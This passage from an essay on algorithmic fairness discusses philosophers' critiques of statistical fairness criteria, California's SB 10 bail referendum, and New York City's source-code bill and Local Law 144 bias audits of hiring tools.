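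Judging a rule by its consequences is also a moral position. A person might oppose the use of race in medicine on principle, even knowing that a program without it would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients, who would benefit from a test. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider this view defensible if those who hold it acknowledge the harm.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks reasoning can go further in sorting good definitions from bad. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he looks for a program that is beyond doubt fair and checks which definitions it violates. If a fair program can violate a definition, fairness doesn't require meeting that definition.

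In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The coins are weighted, and each is marked with its true chance of landing heads. The program reads the mark, uses it as the score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It takes no account of the room. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their marks imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
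| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the error rates and the precision are unequal. The program violates all of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers except calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. This is infra-marginality again. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, because half the coins land heads in each room. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. He thinks calibration may well be a real requirement, since without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups.

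In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with three colleagues, arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Other critics object to Hedden's example of the rooms. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that there is special reason to care when a program works less well for a group because of past injustice, and Hedden's rooms have no such history. Hedden acknowledges these differences but answers that a single counterexample is enough. He is right about any rule meant to hold for all groups, but his example doesn't refute the narrower rule that error rates should be equal between groups with a history of oppression and everyone else.

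Calibration also leaves choices open. Lily Hu, another critic in the encyclopedia, points out that scores calibrated for Black and white people may not be calibrated for every other group to which those people belong, so someone has to decide which groups count. Hedden's claim is about predictions, whereas a court makes decisions, and he allows that the best response to injustice may be to use different thresholds for different groups when acting on a fair prediction. In an earlier blog post, he conceded that altering an already fair program might be "second best" if reparations and similar reforms are politically impossible.

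His argument is still a good reason to doubt that the choice is arbitrary. Arithmetic shows which criteria the coin program violates, but the premise that the program is fair is a moral judgment. If the argument succeeds, moral reasoning has ruled out some answers, which a theorem could not do.

### Green on the inequality behind the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only because researchers study the moment of decision in isolation. He says it arises when an oppressed group is more likely to have a trait, such as a high risk of arrest, and the policy punishes people for that trait.

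A perfect predictor would remove the mathematical conflict and leave both conditions in place. With Broward County's base rates, it would label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants high-risk. It would be calibrated and have no false positives, yet a court that jailed everyone with the label would jail a larger share of Black defendants. Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, so in his view the court would be punishing people for conditions that society had imposed on them. Castro similarly argues that classification parity and calibration test only whether people apply rules equally and impartially, which they can do even when the rules are unjust.

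Green proposes reducing both the inequality that feeds into a decision and the harm the decision does to people who are judged unfavourably. In college admissions, that would mean narrowing the racial gap in schooling and making a comfortable life depend less on a degree. For bail, reducing the harm would mean that a high-risk label no longer led to jail. Green calls this approach "substantive", by which he means more than fairness of outcomes. He rejects Aristotle's principle as a guide because it takes existing differences between people as given.

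The 2026 course covers some of this. Reich and Sahami quote a passage from Lyndon Johnson's 1965 speech at Howard University about a man brought to the starting line of a race after years in chains. They also cite the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, and warn that technical fixes may weaken the drive for "more far-reaching aims".

Green argues persuasively that a court shouldn't treat choosing a formula as all that justice requires. But schools and neighbourhoods take years to change, and judges need a rule for the defendants they see in the meantime. Green's remedies also require value judgments. A government with limited money has to choose between better schools and support for people on bail. He would choose whatever does most to reduce social hierarchy, a moral standard that other people dispute.

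### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the officials who use a program and the people it affects, so it is a category error to ask whether the program alone is fair. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, comparing error rates by race couldn't settle whether the state may jail people for crimes they have not committed. Journalists found that one hiring tool gave the same video interview a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women identically and still be insulting to everyone it scores.

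Outcomes also depend on the officials who use the scores. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in setting bail than judges in racially mixed cities. Within any one county, the two groups benefited about equally.

Narayanan also questions the first step of the argument, that someone must state a goal in advance. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials find out how much they value safety or freedom by choosing between actual policies, rather than by ranking their values first and then looking for a policy to match. If that's so, a city council can't sensibly say how much equal false positive rates matter before it knows what it would have to give up to get them.

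Choosing a definition is still a value judgment. Narayanan discusses Amazon's free same-day delivery in 2016, when white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered it. He thinks that how much disparity is acceptable and how far a company must make up for past injustice are political questions that no definition can answer. He still sees a use for the statistics. In a textbook, he and two co-authors describe unequal error rates as a meaningful warning sign that a system may be discriminatory, though they say nobody should treat equal rates as a constraint that a program must satisfy. People who rely on such warning signs must still decide which ones to look for and when to act.

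Lindblom's point does affect how to ask the question. Most people have no considered opinion on calibration, but they can compare policies when they see what each would do. In the survey about rides to court, respondents saw how many people each option would keep out of jail and how many of those were Black, and could choose without picking a definition of fairness.

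## Who should decide, and how algorithms should be governed

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein want the public to choose the definition of fairness through democratic institutions. In a 2021 interview with Stanford HAI, Reich explained that citizens have different values, and he described democracy as a design for "fairly refereeing and resolving" their disagreements. He thinks it is a mistake to expect democracy to optimize anything. He objected that people inside companies now make such choices for everyone else, and he cited Mark Zuckerberg, who governs what more than 3 billion people can say online. He also rejected the argument that people can stop using a product they dislike, comparing it to telling someone who complains about potholes to stop driving. A defendant who objects to COMPAS has even less choice, because he can't take his case to a county that doesn't use it.

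Weinstein told students in 2019 that who weighs competing values is a question of "governance, politics and power", Stanford News reported. In the 2026 slides, Reich and Sahami write that a fair outcome depends on what a society thinks fairness requires, and that working this out "demands engagement in politics".

Disagreement about values doesn't by itself show that the public should decide. People disagree about religion too, and most democracies leave that to each person. Bail is different because a court needs one rule for everybody, so everyone who has to live under it has a claim to a say in it. This is a good argument that they are entitled to choose, but it doesn't show that they will choose well, since a fair vote can produce a bad rule.

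### California's vote on risk scores

Reich and Sahami's test case is Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), a 2018 California law that would have replaced money bail with risk scores. Under money bail, defendants pay to go home before trial. Reich and Sahami point out that a rich person charged with a serious offence can pay, while a poor person charged with a minor one stays in jail and may lose a job.

Under the replacement, as summarised in the California Legislature's *CA SB10*, most people arrested for misdemeanours would go home without any assessment. A new agency, Pretrial Assessment Services, would score the others and could release those it rated low-risk. Each court would have to adopt a rule for releasing people rated medium-risk. Judges would make the final decision about defendants the agency did not release, using the scores as advice, according to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving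 Cash Bail in California*. Each of the state's 58 counties would build or buy its own scoring tool, and a review for bias would follow in 2023.

Governor Jerry Brown signed the law in August 2018, saying it would treat "rich and poor alike" fairly. The bail industry then forced a referendum, so the law never took effect. In November 2020, voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have kept the law, by 9,358,226 votes (56.4%) to 7,232,380 (43.6%), according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020). Governor Gavin Newsom and the state Democratic Party supported the Yes campaign, which outspent its opponents $15 million to $8 million, the North Coast Journal reported.

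The opponents had little in common. Bail companies, which would have lost their business, and police groups campaigned for a No vote, but so did the California NAACP, the ACLU of Southern California and Human Rights Watch, all critics of money bail. Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) argues that the law would have brought in racially biased tools, given judges almost unlimited discretion to jail people, and probably increased detention before trial. The ACLU of Northern California had sponsored the original bill but found the final version "deeply flawed" and stayed neutral. Local News Matters reported that 27 academics withdrew their support, mainly because the tools did not distinguish the chance of violence from the chance of any arrest.

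A single yes-or-no question can't separate these views. Suppose 44% of voters wanted risk scores, 30% wanted to keep money bail, and 26% wanted to abolish money bail without bringing in scores. If everyone in the last two groups voted No, the measure would lose 56% to 44% and money bail would remain, although 70% of voters wanted to end it. The split between the two kinds of No voter is invented, since a ballot doesn't record reasons, but the example shows why a legislature can't learn from the result what to do next.

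The vote did not choose a definition of fairness either, because SB 10 did not contain one. According to Human Rights Watch's *California's New Money Bail Reform Won't Actually Reform Unjust System* (2018), the bill did not define which factors a tool could use and had no effective way to reduce bias. Who counts as high-risk can also depend on which outcome a tool predicts. *Improving California Bail*, by Gerchick et al., describes a 25-year-old arrested on a drug charge, with two drug convictions and two missed court dates. He scores 5 out of 7, which is high-risk, on a scale for failing to appear in court, but 1 out of 7 on a scale for new violent crime. A Yes vote would have let officials and the companies that sell the tools choose between these scales, and between calibration and equal error rates.

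Reich and Sahami ask their students how they would have voted, and give them five tests for any such system:

- Efficiency: does it improve public safety?
- Fairness: is it fair, or does it increase bias?
- Transparency: can people understand how it works?
- Due process: can people appeal against its judgment?
- Privacy: does it use information that people reasonably expect to stay private?

SB 10 did badly on transparency and due process if Human Rights Watch was right that defendants could not see or challenge their scores or the data behind them. Voters might rank the tests differently, and one who cared most about wealth discrimination could reasonably accept an opaque score to end money bail.

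Algorithms remained in California's courts after the No vote. At least 49 of the 58 counties already had risk tools, though some may have gone unused, according to Vice's *California Bill Would Mandate Crime Prediction Algorithms Instead of Cash Bail*. A 2019 law, SB 36, governs the ones in use. Agencies must check at least every three years that a tool's predictions are accurate, and the state courts' rule-making body publishes yearly figures on release and possible bias, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. So even after a statewide vote, an ordinary statute and a body of court administrators still provided the oversight of risk scores.

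### Judges with and without scores

Whether scores make the public safer is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because courts find out whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. Reich and Sahami give the example of judges who see gang tattoos on some young people and release only those without them. A program trained on the released group, without data on tattoos, would rate young people as fairly safe and underestimate the risk of those the judges had jailed.

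A 2017 study by Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the theorem about risk scores, and other colleagues found a partial way to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done, by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 are rearrested. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 are rearrested. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and count the 10 that the program rates riskiest as jailed. If 7 of those 10 were rearrested, the remaining 80 account for 13 rearrests, compared with 16 among the 80 the strict judge released. The method depends on the two judges getting similar cases.

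Reich and Sahami call the results "pretty compelling". Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. Of those released, 56% failed to appear in court and 62% were rearrested. Strict judges jailed people from all levels of risk. If they had chosen the riskiest instead, they could have jailed half as many people with the same predicted level of crime.

These figures apply only if courts follow the program's ranking. Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of what happens when a judge merely receives a score from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The score had "little overall impact" on the judge's decisions or on arrestees' later behavior. The two findings are compatible, since a good ranking can't prevent crime if judges take little notice of it. But the studies used different tools in different courts, so the gap between their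 results doesn't measure how much benefit is lost when judges use their discretion. An algorithm also isn't guaranteed to produce a better ranking. A study cited in the slides found COMPAS no better at predicting crime than random people online.

A county that buys a tool must therefore decide who sees the score, when and in what form, and how much weight it carries. The weight is the hardest to decide. Letting judges overrule the score brings back their own biases, as the book warns, but if the score is binding, defendants lose the chance to argue with a judge. Raphling, of Human Rights Watch, raised both problems in an interview with Courthouse News. He objected that judges could keep low-risk people in jail, but also said that "at least with judges you can challenge them", whereas a score has an air of scientific authority.

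### Publishing the source code

New York City tried to give the public the power to challenge a program. In 2017, City Council member James Vacca proposed a bill requiring city agencies to publish the source code of any algorithm they used to "target services, impose penalties, or police persons" (quoted in Shin, 2023, *Algorithmic decision-making and fairness*). The bill would also have let people enter their own data and see the result.

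Critics objected that the bill would expose private data and trade secrets and that few people would understand the code. The council reduced the bill to one that set up a task force, and city agencies didn't have to cooperate with it. In 2019 the task force recommended more guidance, more resources and regular reporting by agencies. The task force's critics wanted the public to have a say before an agency bought a tool, a right to sue, and an explanation of any decision within 20 days.

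Vacca's bill would have revealed less than it seemed to. The source code of the perceptron in the hiring example is a few lines of arithmetic that stay the same whatever the program learns. The penalty for "women's" appears only in the weights, and a reader would need the training data to see where it came from. In a larger model, even the weights may be impossible to interpret. Reich and Sahami describe a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to recognize features of the X-ray machine. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the type of machine helped predict disease.

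People who want to contest a decision may find an explanation of their own case more useful. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state specific reasons, which might tell an applicant what to correct. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, instead entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Neither requirement prevents the use of proxies, and a lender could honestly name one as its reason.

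A follow-up audit by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that by 2026 New York City still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools and had no formal process for public concerns about them, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. In 2025 the city council passed laws requiring a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to assess the tools and handle complaints. As of August 2026, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

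### Audits and Local Law 144

An audit can test what a program does even if nobody can read its code. Reich told Stanford HAI that independent auditors should inspect algorithmic decisions, especially in public institutions. Reich and Sahami teach that auditors can inspect the code, collect results from users, or create fake users who differ only in one trait, such as sex. In Germany, more than 3,000 people donated their credit records so that activists could study the country's main credit-scoring company. A US federal court ruled in 2020 that researchers who create fake accounts to study discrimination do not break the computer fraud law, though a website's owner can still sue them.

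Who pays the auditor also matters. The slides cite research by Duflo and colleagues (2013) on pollution audits, in which auditors systematically reported plants' emissions as just below the legal limit. When the auditors' pay came from a common pool, they reported more truthfully.

New York City passed the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit compares groups by sex and race using the calculation behind the 80% rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for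 women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing it. Setting no minimum is also a decision about fairness. The council chose a version of disparate impact as the measure and left job seekers, courts and federal regulators to judge the result.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the law a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students to search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

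These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use the same program, but the law requires an audit only from the one that gives the score more weight than the interview. Outsiders can't see how a company weighs the score, or whether a company with no posted audit uses a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

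The published audits look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Some also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has a reason to withhold a poor result, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win a larger sum.

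Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that counting applicants whose race or sex was unknown could often have changed the result. If 20 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the women's true selection rate would have been 40 out of 120, or 33%. Their ratio would have been 0.67 instead of 0.8.

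The city did little to find such problems. In December 2025, an audit by the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

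Federal policy may further weaken Local Law 144, which relies partly on employers' fear that a low ratio will attract the EEOC's attention. That attention is less likely now that the Justice Department has issued its June 2026 opinion against the agency's guidelines and the EEOC plans to rescind parts of them, though private lawsuits remain possible. Employers might then publish their ratios more freely and have less reason to fix the problems they find. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

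### The case against wider participation

Reich and Sahami quote to their students a philosopher who opposes having more people take part in more decisions about algorithms, a step that may seem to follow if the public should settle questions of fairness. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that broad participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, is "morally myopic", and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the call for it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

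New York's experience supports him on several points. A hotline that sends complaints to the wrong office is an administrative failure that inviting more people to complain would not fix. Consultation can also favour those with time and money. The city held two rounds of public comment on the rules for Local Law 144, and *Auditing the Audits* cites research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools the law covers. In California, more than 16 million people voted on risk scores without deciding what the scores should measure.

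Reich has since written an essay with Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and three other scholars, *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, that offers a partial reply, although it addresses technology companies and doesn't mention Himmelreich. They reject the companies' use of "democratizing" to mean giving more people access to AI. They use the word to mean collective governance through lasting institutions that treat different people's perspectives fairly. They think such governance has value in itself and is particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes. It doesn't require a referendum on every threshold, and they and Himmelreich largely agree on the need for better institutions.

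They differ on how much the people affected should take part. Himmelreich's objection to moral myopia also applies to officials, who may miss a harm that defendants or job applicants could point out at once. An agency could set a threshold itself after publishing how many people in each group would be jailed or released and hearing from those people, and then answer to an elected council for the choice.

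*Reboot Required*, a hostile review of *System Error* in the Washington Free Beacon, accuses Reich, Sahami and Weinstein of invoking democracy to cover rule by experts, with bureaucrats in place of technologists. This charge overlooks a difference between officials and companies. New York's enforcement failures became public because an elected comptroller had the power to inspect the department's work, and voters have no comparable power over a company that sells risk scores. The reviewer also complains that the three advise paying attention to what fairness means in particular contexts without explaining what to do in practice. That complaint has some force, since neither the referendum nor the audit law settled how to trade one kind of error against another.
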